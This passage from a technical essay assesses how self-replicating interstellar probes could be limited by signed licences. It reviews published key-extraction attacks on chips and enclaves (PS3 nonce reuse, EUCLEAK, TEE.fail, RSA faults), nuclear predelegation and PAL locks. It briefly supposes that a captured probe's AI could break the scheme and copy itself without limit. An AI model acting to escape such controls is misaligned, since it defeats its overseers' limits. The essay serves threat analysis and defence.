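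Error correction can in principle preserve a state for much longer than the hardware could alone, by spreading each protected qubit (the quantum version of a bit) over many physical ones and repairing them continually. The difficulty depends on how many protected qubits a key needs. Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, cut the number from the order of λ⁴ to λ², where λ is a measure of security. If λ is 128 and constant factors are ignored, this is a reduction from 268 million protected qubits to 16,384. If one error ruins the key, each protected qubit would need an average life of about 250 million years to give a 16,384-qubit key a 99 per cent chance of lasting 150 years.

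*Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Huang, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the size further, in some cases to the order of λ. By the same rough calculation, the required life falls to about 2 million years. The researchers still expect long-lasting quantum memory to remain one of the most challenging resources for quantum computers. The memory would also need uninterrupted power for a century and a half. If it failed, the probe could not license any copies, so the failure would at least be safe.

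### How long the algorithm lasts

All of these limits work only if nobody can forge signatures. Every probe carries the public half of the root key. If an attacker found a fast way to calculate a private key from its public half, they could calculate the root private key and sign certificates with no limits, without breaking into any signing module.

Public-key signatures are about fifty years old, which is a third of one generation in the reference mission. Institutions are already retiring the earliest kinds because quantum computers threaten them. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to replacing them. The US government has moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration as Google phases out*). From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate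 authority keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve scheme. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's work on quantum-resistant schemes, told Johnson that newly found flaws had also eliminated at least one of the newer algorithms in every round of evaluation so far.

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published results about lattices, the regular grids of points that many quantum-resistant schemes depend on. One of these schemes is ML-DSA, whose short signatures would let a probe carry billions of licences. ML-DSA uses structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that keeps keys small. One of Anthropic's AI models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern.

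Under exponential growth, doubling n, the size of each structured part, squares the work of an attack. The new algorithm's work grows more slowly, roughly like n raised to the power of its logarithm. If the work were exactly that, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸¹, where squaring would give 2¹²⁸. The real algorithm starts from far more work. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less work than that, but still far more than anyone can carry out.

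ML-DSA also keeps n fixed at 256 and gains strength by adding more parts. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the new attack has an advantage only when n is extremely large, and recommends that current users do nothing for now. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards.

These assessments concern the attacks known today, but a 20-hop expansion would need its scheme to stay secure for about three thousand years. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and does not know whether the improvements will affect practical systems. It also mentions a separate line of attack on structured lattices that needs no quantum computer and builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain computational problems are. Other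 findings by Anthropic strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, and so for learning with errors and the one-shot signatures that depend on it.

Hash-based signatures have a safer foundation. According to NIST, the security of a properly implemented scheme depends only on nobody being able to find an input that gives a chosen hash. For a 256-bit hash, the best known quantum method of finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Attackers have broken individual hash functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1, by finding two inputs with the same hash, but not by finding an input for a hash chosen in advance. Theorists have proved that any secure signature scheme requires some one-way function to exist, so a discovery that no such functions exist would also make lattice signatures and every other kind insecure.

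Enforcing a quota takes slightly more than protection from outside forgers, because a captor who could prepare two licences with the same digest could use one signature, and so one leaf, for both. XMSS and LMS mix an unpredictable number into the digest when signing, so two licences prepared in advance would no longer share a digest. This works only if the module, not the captor, chooses the number.

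CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Neither would burden a probe much. If its verifier required both a lattice signature and a hash-based signature on every certificate, a forger would have to break both schemes.

The panel's other advice, to make each scheme quickly replaceable, is much harder to follow. An order to change schemes needs a signature, and once the old scheme is broken, a forger can sign such orders too. The origin could put a spare root key of a different type in every probe at launch and reserve it for that order. The order would still take a century to reach hop 10, and a capable AI on a captured probe might have found the same break on its own long before then.

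## Extracting keys from devices the attacker owns

Only the hardware protects the private key inside a probe's signing module, so a captor who defeats the hardware doesn't need to break the signature scheme. Manufacturers on Earth face the same problem when they sell video players, game consoles and login tokens that contain secret keys, because some customers spend years trying to extract the keys.

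### HDCP's master secret

HDCP encrypts video sent by cable between devices such as a disc player and a television, and lets each device check that the other has a licence. A central authority uses one master secret to calculate every device's private key. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that anyone with the private keys of about 40 devices could work out the master secret in a few seconds on a desktop computer.

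Each device has a public key, a row of 40 bits with 20 ones, and a private key made of 40 large numbers. The flaw is that if some public keys add or subtract to give another device's public key, the same arithmetic on their private keys gives that device's private key. Suppose the rows had only four bits, and the attacker owned devices A, B and C, with public keys 1100, 0011 and 1010. Adding A's to B's and subtracting C's gives 0101, the public key of a fourth device. The same sum on the three private keys gives the fourth device's private key, so the attacker doesn't need access to that device. In the real scheme, an attacker with 40 sufficiently varied keys can compute every other private key.

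Forty keys picked at random are varied enough to reveal the master secret about 30 per cent of the time, and fifty almost always are. Devices disclose their public keys freely, so an attacker can check a set before opening any of them. An attacker could also buy the keys, since the authority sold manufacturers 10,000 pairs for $16,000. Revoking stolen keys would not have helped, because an attacker with the master secret can generate new ones that are on no revocation list. In an earlier note, Crosby had suggested issuing at most 39 keys or giving up, arguing that designers lose anyway once someone can examine their hardware.

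In September 2010, someone anonymously posted the HDCP master secret online. Intel confirmed that the secret produced working device keys, as TechSpot reported, and pointed to legal remedies against anyone who sold devices based on it. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP "a dead letter" as a security measure. It is unclear whether the poster used the 2001 method or had help from an insider.

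An ordinary certificate chain doesn't have this weakness. Each probe's key pair comes from its own random numbers, so the origin never calculates the private key, and the certificate only adds a signature to the public key. Even a million stolen delegated keys don't help a thief calculate the root key, because they are unrelated to it. The thief also has the signatures in the certificates, but cryptographers accept a signature scheme only if an attacker who has seen many signatures still can't forge another.

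Certificates don't prevent cloning. Crosby and colleagues considered having the authority sign HDCP's public keys and concluded that this would stop attackers from inventing new devices, but not from copying the keys of existing ones.

### Two signatures from the PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3 was meant to run only programs that Sony had signed. The private key stayed with Sony, so nobody could find it by opening a console. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow announced that it could calculate the key from Sony's signatures. *Console Hacking 2010*, the group's slides by bushing, marcan and colleagues, gives the algebra.

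The console used ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. To sign a program with the digest e, the signer picks a new random number m and calculates two numbers, R and S. R depends only on m and on public values. With k as the private key, the other number is

S = (e + kR) / m.

(As in RSA, the real calculation works with remainders.) If two signatures use the same m, they also have the same R, and subtracting one S from the other eliminates the private key:

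S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / m.

The digests and signatures are public, so anyone can solve this for m and then find the key:

m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R.

Suppose k is 7, m is 5 and R is 3. Digests of 4 and 9 give S values of (4 + 21) / 5 = 5 and (9 + 21) / 5 = 6. An observer who sees only the digests and signatures can calculate m as (9 − 4) / (6 − 5) = 5, then k as (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7.

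Sony had used the same m repeatedly. Days after the talk, the hacker George Hotz published the PlayStation 3's root key, which let anyone sign programs that appeared to come from Sony, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011).

The group had also extracted decryption keys from the console itself, through the code that loads Sony's list of revoked programs. That code copied the list into protected memory and used the length stated in the list without checking it, so an overlong list could overwrite the program stored next to it. Sony could not update the earliest start-up code, and bushing and colleagues considered the chain of trust broken for every console already sold.

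A probe in the reference mission signs two licences, just enough for this calculation. If its random number generator got stuck, anyone who obtained both licences could calculate its delegated key. Verifiers would not detect the fault, because both signatures would be valid. The same fault at the origin would expose the root key to anyone with two certificates signed by that key.

The PlayStation 3 had gone unbroken for four years, while most other devices on the group's list were broken within twelve months. The group attributed this to Sony originally letting owners run Linux, which gave skilled hobbyists little reason to attack the console. It was broken about a year after Sony began to withdraw that option. A signing module that has gone unbroken for centuries may likewise have lasted because few people tried to break it.

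### EUCLEAK and certified security chips

Secure elements are small chips that store keys and sign with them, found in bank cards, passports and login tokens. They resemble a probe's signing module more than a game console does, because their designers assume that the chip will fall into an adversary's hands. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) extracted the private key from a YubiKey 5, a widely used login token whose secure element is made by Infineon.

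The attack uses the same formula as the PlayStation 3 calculation, so anyone who learns m for a single signature can calculate the private key. Infineon's chip chose a new m for each signature, but one step in dividing by m took slightly longer for some numbers than for others. A small antenna held close to the chip picked up these differences in the chip's radio emissions.

The equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker needs the token for a few minutes. The analysis took about 24 hours, and Roche expected better software to cut this to less than one hour. In 2021 Roche's company, NinjaLab, attacked an older chip in Google's Titan token, which took about ten hours with the device.

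Preparing the attack took two years. The YubiKey generates its private keys internally and never outputs them, which made the signal hard to interpret. Roche therefore bought a cheap smartcard with a similar chip, on which he could choose the key, and used it as a "training device". The smartcard could also check signatures. Checking involves no secrets, so chip designers may leave some protections out of that operation, and Roche studied it to learn how the chip did its arithmetic.

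The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of security certification. Infineon has since written a patch, and Yubico, which makes the token, replaced the vulnerable code in May 2024. But Yubico doesn't allow new firmware on tokens it has already sold, and NinjaLab lists all tokens with earlier firmware as affected. Similarly, the origin could send out an improved design for future modules, but a flaw in the hardware of modules already in flight would remain.

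### Tapping a processor's memory

An enclave is a protected area of an ordinary processor that is supposed to keep a program's data secret even from the computer's owner. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave stores in main memory. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that certain code is running on genuine hardware. A distant user can check the attestation before trusting the machine with secrets.

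In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the processor and its memory. Two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, only record the data passing through it. The processors they target always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker can therefore store known values, note their encrypted forms, and recognise those forms when the enclave signs something. WireTap obtained a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

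The third attack, Battering RAM, alters the signals so that the attacker can reach protected memory. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, warns that it leaves no trace. On AMD processors it doesn't need a key. The researchers got genuine hardware to attest to a machine that contained a backdoor by replaying old memory contents (Keysight, 2025).

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended WireTap to the newest type of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but they used outdated second-hand analysers, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted a fully updated Intel machine's key for certifying attestation keys, which let them create their own attestation keys and sign false attestations on any computer. A captor could do something similar with a probe's power to create issuers. They also passed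 off an attestation from another computer's Nvidia graphics processor as their own. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but the attacker must also control the operating system.

One target, a blockchain network called Secret, kept the same master key in the enclave of every computer that validated transactions, so breaking into one enclave exposed the whole network's confidential data.

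Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem in these processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both exclude such physical attacks from what the products are meant to resist. Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption through an update. Some users now check that a machine is in a trusted data centre before sending it secrets, but this would not help with a captured probe.

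A well-designed signing module could avoid these three attacks. The weak encryption was a compromise that let Intel raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A signing module needs far less memory and can keep all of it on the same chip as the processor, so there is no connection between them to tap.

Attacks on the chip itself are harder to avoid. Raspberry Pi invited researchers to break the protections on its RP2350 microcontroller, then released a revised version that fixed several of the flaws they found. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on the revised version. The chip's owner can permanently disable debugging access. The team used the faint light that working circuits emit to locate the part of the chip that controls this access, then turned access back on with laser pulses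 and read out a secret.

*New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 other researchers defeated the limit on PIN attempts in the security chips of AMD and some Intel computers, which cuts the time needed to guess a PIN from years to days. A quota on licences would, like this limit, be a count kept in hardware.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What the attackers obtained |
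|---|---|---|---|
| EUCLEAK | About €10,000 | A few minutes with the opened token | The token's private signing key |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | The server, with an interposer fitted | An Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Protected memory, and a false attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The server's memory slot and operating system | Intel's key for certifying attestation keys, and signing keys from programs on AMD |
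| RP2350 laser attack | About $250,000 | The chip, with destructive preparation | A secret in the chip's permanent memory |

These cases make chips look easier to break than they are, because researchers rarely publish failed attacks. But they are strong evidence that a chip isn't necessarily secure just because it has been certified and used for years.

### Keys leaked by accident

A random error can disclose a mutated probe's key even though nobody aboard is trying to extract it. In 1997, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that a single mistake in calculating an RSA signature can reveal the private key.

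Software usually speeds up RSA by splitting the work between the two secret primes. In the earlier example, the primes were 3 and 11, and the signature on the message 4 was 16. The signer can calculate the signature's remainder for each prime separately, getting 1 when dividing by 3 and 5 when dividing by 11. The only number below 33 with both remainders is 16.

Suppose a cosmic ray changes the 5 to an 8. The signer combines 1 and 8 and releases 19 as the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key by raising 19 to the 3rd power and dividing by 33, which leaves 28 instead of 4. The difference between 28 and 4 is 24. Because the half for the prime 3 was correct, this difference is a multiple of 3, but it isn't a multiple of 11. The largest number that divides both 24 and 33 is therefore 3, one of the secret primes, and the private key follows from it. Finding a common divisor is quick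 even for numbers with hundreds of digits. (The original method compared a faulty signature with a correct one. Arjen Lenstra pointed out that the faulty one is enough if the message is known.)

Signing errors have exposed private keys in practice even when no attacker caused them. In *Passive SSH Key Compromise via Lattices* (2023), Keegan Ryan, Kaiwen He, George Arnold Sullivan and Nadia Heninger examined about 5.2 billion records of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. They found more than 590,000 invalid RSA signatures, of which over 4,900 revealed a private key. Many came from the same machines, so the team recovered 189 different keys. Their method works for an eavesdropper who doesn't know the secret part of the signed message. Researchers had believed that this secrecy protected SSH from such eavesdroppers.

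About one record in a million revealed a key. At that rate, about one of the roughly one million licences in a 20-hop expansion would reveal its signer's key. The true figure could be very different, because radiation is harsher between stars than on Earth and the errors in the SSH data were concentrated in a few faulty devices.

A captured probe that receives the faulty signature could use the leaked key to copy itself without limit, even though the mutated probe that produced the signature would not try to. An accident at one star can therefore give an attacker at another star a key that no amount of tamper protection would have kept safe.

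The standard defence is for the module to check each signature with its own public key before releasing it, and to discard any that fails. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, does this. The added computation is negligible on a probe that signs twice in 50 years. A separate circuit should do the check, so that the same fault is unlikely to affect both the signing and the check.

This check doesn't catch the PlayStation 3's mistake, because signatures with a repeated random number are valid. A signer can prevent that mistake by calculating this number from the private key and the message, so that different messages get different numbers even if the random number generator fails. But if the module signs the same message twice and a fault affects one attempt, it may produce two different signatures from the same number, which can expose the key. Leon Groot Bruinderink and Peter Pessl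 showed in 2018 that such faults also expose keys in lattice schemes like ML-DSA. ML-DSA's default method therefore mixes fresh randomness with the key and the message.

Before a module retries a faulty one-time signature with the same leaf, it must discard the faulty signature and make sure nobody has seen it. Faults can also make a verifier accept a bad licence, but that is a separate failure that exposes no key. *Hardware voltage glitching with success in seconds* (Laskov, 2026) reports that researchers at Keysight made a test chip accept a wrong password in a similar way within 142 seconds.

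### What a captor has that a thief on Earth lacks

The laboratories that certify secure chips grade an attack by the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it requires, and by whether the attacker needs practice samples with known keys. These requirements would do little to slow a captor aboard a probe.

Roche needed two years, largely to work out how an undocumented chip did its arithmetic. A captured probe carries the complete design, because it has to build the same module for its copies. A captor can use the probe to make practice modules with chosen keys and destroy as many as needed while learning. Two years is 4 per cent of the building stage in the reference mission, and a captor need not keep to that schedule. A factory able to make advanced chips would also need instruments for inspecting them, so the probe in effect already carries the $250,000 laboratory.

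The key that the parent certified exists in only one module, and a mistake by the captor may destroy it. A module that reacts to tampering is therefore of some use even against an attacker with unlimited time, though the captor can practise on replicas until a mistake is unlikely. An origin should probably assume that a patient and capable captor will eventually get the key.

### The parent as manufacturer

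Makers of secure chips assume that nobody tampers with a chip before it leaves the factory. For example, Intel's attestations depend on keys that link each processor to Intel. A captured parent probe breaks that assumption because it builds its child's module.

One option is to copy the parent's private key into the child. The parent's module must then be able to export its key and recognise a genuine receiving module. Companies can transfer keys between modules because a trusted manufacturer has certified both. But a captor can use a captured factory to build a receiving module that passes every test and reveals the key, and so can extract the key through the export function.

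Copying also puts the same key in every probe, as in the Secret network. By hop 10 of the reference mission, 1,023 probes would hold it. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being captured, the chance of at least one capture is about 64 per cent, and a single capture exposes the entire family's key. A depth limit would not help either, because copying the key does not create a new certificate for each generation.

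It is much better for the child to generate its own key pair and for the parent to certify the public half. The chance that some probe is captured is the same, but the captor gains only the powers in that probe's certificate. The remaining weakness is that a captured parent could build a module with predictable keys.

The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar problem in a 1984 lecture. He showed how a corrupted compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, could insert a hidden entrance into a login program. It could also insert the corruption into every later version of the compiler, even when programmers compiled it from clean source code. A captured factory could do the same with signing modules, and each corrupted child could then corrupt its own offspring. The digest in the licence would not reveal this, because it covers the building instructions, which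 would be unaltered, and not the machine that the factory builds.

An attestation from the child's module can prove different things depending on where its key came from and who built it.

| | Parent's key copied into the child | Child generates its own key |
|---|---|---|
| If every builder was honest | Some machine with the family's key signed, but not which one | This particular module signed, running the code it reports |
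| If the parent was captured | Nothing about the child, since the captor may have signed | Someone holds the child's private key, perhaps the captor as well |
| If a thief extracts one key | Nothing about any probe in the family | Nothing about that probe, or about descendants certified after the theft |

Even a sound attestation describes only the module and the code inside it, so a genuine module in a captured probe can produce a true attestation while the captor controls everything around it. The module also needs to include the child's public key in the attestation. Otherwise, a captor could use one good module to supply attestations for many bad machines, much as Chuang and colleagues used another computer's Nvidia attestation.

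A parent could inspect the modules its factory makes. Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Chips unter Kontrolle?* introduces a team in Germany that opens chips to look for manipulation. In a 2023 test, Endres Puschner and colleagues compared microscope images of chips with their designs and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. Opening a chip this way destroys it, but the parent could make twenty modules, open nineteen at random and install the last. This would be a good test for faults in the factory but useless against a captor, who could falsify the images or swap the module after the inspection.

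### Defences

A self-erasing module destroys its key when it detects tampering. IBM's 4758, a security module from the late 1990s, kept its keys in battery-powered memory behind a mesh of fine conductors. Breaking the mesh triggered erasure, as did unusual voltages, temperatures or radiation. A probe's module would need similar sensors that could distinguish an attack from the normal cold and radiation of a century in interstellar space. If the settings were too sensitive, the module would erase its key in flight and end the line of delegation, though that is safer than a sensor that never triggers.

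The sensors also have to stay powered for the 150 years between certification and signing. They would have nothing to detect if the captor only sent commands to the module. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at Cambridge extracted keys from a 4758 without opening it, by exploiting a weakness in the commands of its banking software. DigiNotar's intruder got false certificates from intact modules without needing to extract the keys. A module that can do nothing except sign two licences would offer far fewer commands to misuse.

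A physically unclonable function (PUF) calculates a key each time the chip needs it, so there is no stored key to read when the power is off. It does this by measuring tiny random differences between the chip's components, which no factory can reproduce exactly. The measurements have to give the same answer each time, but *Securing Chips From Extreme Heat to Cold* (gHale, 2026) reports that errors increase in conventional designs above 85°C. A new component made of stacked metal oxides works from −50°C to 150°C. Ageing over 150 years could be a harder test than temperature.

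A PUF prevents a captor from making an identical chip, but the captor doesn't need one to get the key. Once the chip has calculated the key, it is an ordinary number that an attack like EUCLEAK could obtain during signing. A captured factory could also install an imitation PUF that always returns a number chosen by the captor.

Building every signing module at the origin would solve the problem of the untrusted factory. The first probe would carry the whole stock and pass a share to each copy. In a 20-hop version of the reference mission, 524,287 probes must sign. If each module weighed 10 grams, the stock would weigh about 5 tonnes, little more than 1 per cent of the 443-ton package in Freitas's design. To reach 100 billion stars by doubling, the first probe would need nearly 700,000 tonnes of modules, so this approach suits only a limited expansion.

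The origin would know every module's public key before launch and could certify each one directly. No probe would need the power to create issuers, and the probes could decide which branches received the modules. A copy could not sign licences without a module from home. Like the salt in Ellery and Eiben's lunar scheme, the modules would be something the probes could not make themselves.

This limit would hold only while the keys stayed inside the modules. A captor would no longer have the modules' blueprints, which could stay at home, but an early probe would carry plenty of spare modules to practise on. Whoever captured the first probe would have more than half a million real modules to attack, and could let most of them erase themselves and still have some left.

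The last modules would also have to wait about 2,850 years before signing. Keeping hundreds of thousands of self-erasing modules powered for that long would be a hard engineering problem, and the oldest microchips are less than seventy years old.

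## Predelegated nuclear authority and locked weapons

If a captor can eventually extract a probe's key, the origin has to decide how much authority to give the probe. Governments with nuclear weapons have faced a similar decision about commanders who might lose contact with the capital during a war. The United States has declassified part of its record, including orders that let some commanders use nuclear weapons without asking the president. It also developed locks that stop anyone without a code from using a weapon.

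### Eisenhower's instructions

Officials called this advance permission predelegation. President Dwight Eisenhower first granted it in April 1956, for use against aircraft attacking the United States. In May 1957 he approved guidelines extending it to cover attacks by sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. The guidelines could not take effect until the State and Defense Departments agreed on detailed instructions, about two and a half years later.

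Much of the delay was over wording. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, an official at the National Security Council, pointed out that a 1958 draft defined an attack as a major assault, yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a large American port. The draft also let commanders assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack came from the Soviet bloc or China. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

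Eisenhower had similar worries. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked that December what a commander would do if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and whether the commander might decide to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the force. He also mentioned the Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major attack.

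The final instructions went to a few senior officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reports that Eisenhower expected only six or seven top commanders to read them and wanted each to certify that nobody else had read them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed these officers to act only when there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide. They had to make sure they did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and the authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president.

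The authority also varied with the harm its use could do. McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, described four situations in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
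| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US, calling for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that does not endanger the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

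An origin could grade a probe's authority in the same way. For example, a delegated key might be enough to replace a copy that failed before departure, while any copy beyond the original plan would need a licence from home.

The rule about losing contact would work badly for probes. From hop 9 onward, no answer from home can arrive before a copy is ready, so the emergency would be permanent. A captor could also create the emergency at any hop by switching off the receiver. Barlow's colonies have a safer rule, under which their permission to build lapses when they stop hearing from home. A captor that cuts the link gains nothing unless it can also disable that rule.

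Presidents John F. Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions largely unchanged until October 1968, when Johnson's advisers recommended a major revision. The existing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was accidental or conventional, and whichever country was responsible (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). Bundy had mentioned only the Soviet Union in his summary. The new orders allowed a limited response against one country, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous" (National Security Archive, *Notes of the Meeting with the President*, 1968). Whether any form of predelegation survives today is not public.

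The dangerous orders had therefore stood for at least four years, although the people responsible for them worked in the same city. Once they noticed the problem, they corrected it quickly. The defense secretary proposed the changes on 25 September, Johnson approved them on 15 October, and the commanders were briefed on 4 November. The new orders took effect only after every commander had heard them. An origin that wanted all its probes to change rules together would have to set a date far enough ahead for the message to reach them all, at least 200 years if the expansion has reached hop 20.

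### Locks inside the weapons

Predelegation concerned officers whom the president trusted, but many other people could get near a weapon. Around 1960, American nuclear weapons sat on runways in allied countries, loaded on aircraft with foreign pilots. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes an account of an inspection at a German airfield, where the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

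In 1962 Kennedy ordered technical controls for the weapons assigned to NATO. The result was the permissive action link, or PAL, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines as a device that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists successive versions with codes of four, six and twelve digits. Most versions lock after a limited number of wrong entries. If a lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have one chance in a thousand of finding a four-digit code and one in 100 billion for a twelve-digit code.

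A thief might also cut into the weapon and wire around the lock. To prevent this, designers put the lock deep inside and added mechanisms that ruin the weapon if someone tampers with it. Anderson describes gas bottles that deform the plutonium core, explosive charges that destroy essential parts, and lopsided detonations that scatter the plutonium without a nuclear explosion. The aim was to defeat even a thief who had the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory, but not the code. Such a thief would be left with damaged parts and have to rebuild the weapon, so bypassing the lock should be about as hard as making a bomb.

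The designers took similar care with the devices that hold the codes. After tests on one of them showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived its self-destruction, programmers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart, so that no such fragment would hold both. A probe's signing module could use the same precaution.

In a licence scheme, though, a permissive action link (PAL) is a verifier rather than a signing module, because it checks a code that comes from elsewhere and cannot produce one. The Department of Defense applies a similar rule to accident prevention. Modern warheads need two separate signals to arm, and the one that shows human intent must come from a person, because designers may not store it in the weapon. A probe with a delegated key breaks this rule because it can generate its own authorization.

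Another feature of warheads, the pairing of a stronglink with a weaklink, would suit probes better. The stronglink is a switch that blocks electricity from the firing system until the right signal arrives. Beside it is the weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate but that fails under less heat or shock. A fire therefore disables the weapon before it can destroy the stronglink. An origin could similarly put a component essential for copying next to the verifier and make it the more fragile of the two. Radiation strong enough to damage the verifier would then probably stop the probe from copying. This would protect well against mutation, but a captor could replace the component.

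A lock's security also depends on the people who install and maintain it. Two decades after PAL development began, about half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit code locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. Others say this was only a secondary code. If Blair was right, officers whose priority was being able to launch had made a working lock almost useless.

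### The letter in the submarine's safe

American submarine crews need an authorization code from outside, but British missile submarines have no lock that requires one. According to Anderson, the British government feared that such a system could leave a submarine unable to arm its missiles if an attack killed the leadership. Officers on the submarine therefore control safes that contain the arming material and a letter from the prime minister, and they can fire if they agree.

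Forces News reports that the prime minister writes the same letter by hand to the captains of all four submarines. The prime minister is thought to choose one of four options: retaliate, hold fire, leave the decision to the captain, or put the submarine under an ally's command. This list is hard to confirm, because Pashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* reported in 2026 that the Ministry of Defence held no information about the options. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* explains that the crew must make a series of checks, such as listening for radio transmissions, before the captain opens the letter. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the old letters unopened.

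Like a licence signed in advance, the letter can go out of date. Naval Gazing (2026) notes that one submarine left port shortly before Tony Blair took office in 1997, carrying the letter of his predecessor, John Major. That letter was out of date only until the patrol ended, whereas a probe at hop 20 would be following instructions nearly three thousand years old. The letter also does not physically control the missiles. Officers who agreed to ignore it could fire anyway, so the system depends on their character and training.

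A Soviet case from the Cuban missile crisis shows both the strength and the weakness of relying on a crew. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the submarine B-59 to make it surface. Anderson recounts that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree, and one, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. This requirement prevented the launch only because Arkhipov judged the situation differently from the captain. Three copies of one control system, given the same false information, would probably all have reached the same conclusion.

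### Wrongful refusal and wrongful approval

People who work on American nuclear weapons speak of the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president authorizes its use and never work otherwise. The two aims conflict because each extra lock is another part that can fail when the order is genuine. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can combine the flexibility war requires with tight control over the weapons.

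A licence scheme has the same conflict. Strict delegation will sometimes strand a healthy probe because its module has failed or its certificate doesn't cover an unexpected situation, while loose delegation will sometimes license a deviant one. For probes, however, the first error does much less harm.

Suppose each probe in the reference mission tries to license two copies, and each attempt is wrongly refused with probability r, independently of the others. Each probe then has 2(1 − r) offspring on average, so an average of (2(1 − r))¹⁹ probes reach hop 20. The probability that refusals eventually end the whole line is (r / (1 − r))² if r is below one half, and 1 if r is one half or more.

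| Chance of wrongful refusal | Average number of probes arriving at hop 20 | Chance that the line eventually ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 524,288 | 0 |
| 1% | about 433,000 | 0.01% |
| 10% | about 71,000 | 1.2% |
| 30% | about 600 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 | 100% |

With one refusal in ten, the expansion would need about three and a half more generations, or roughly 500 years, to reach the planned number. Launching two probes instead of one would cut the chance of total failure from 1.2 per cent to about 0.015 per cent.

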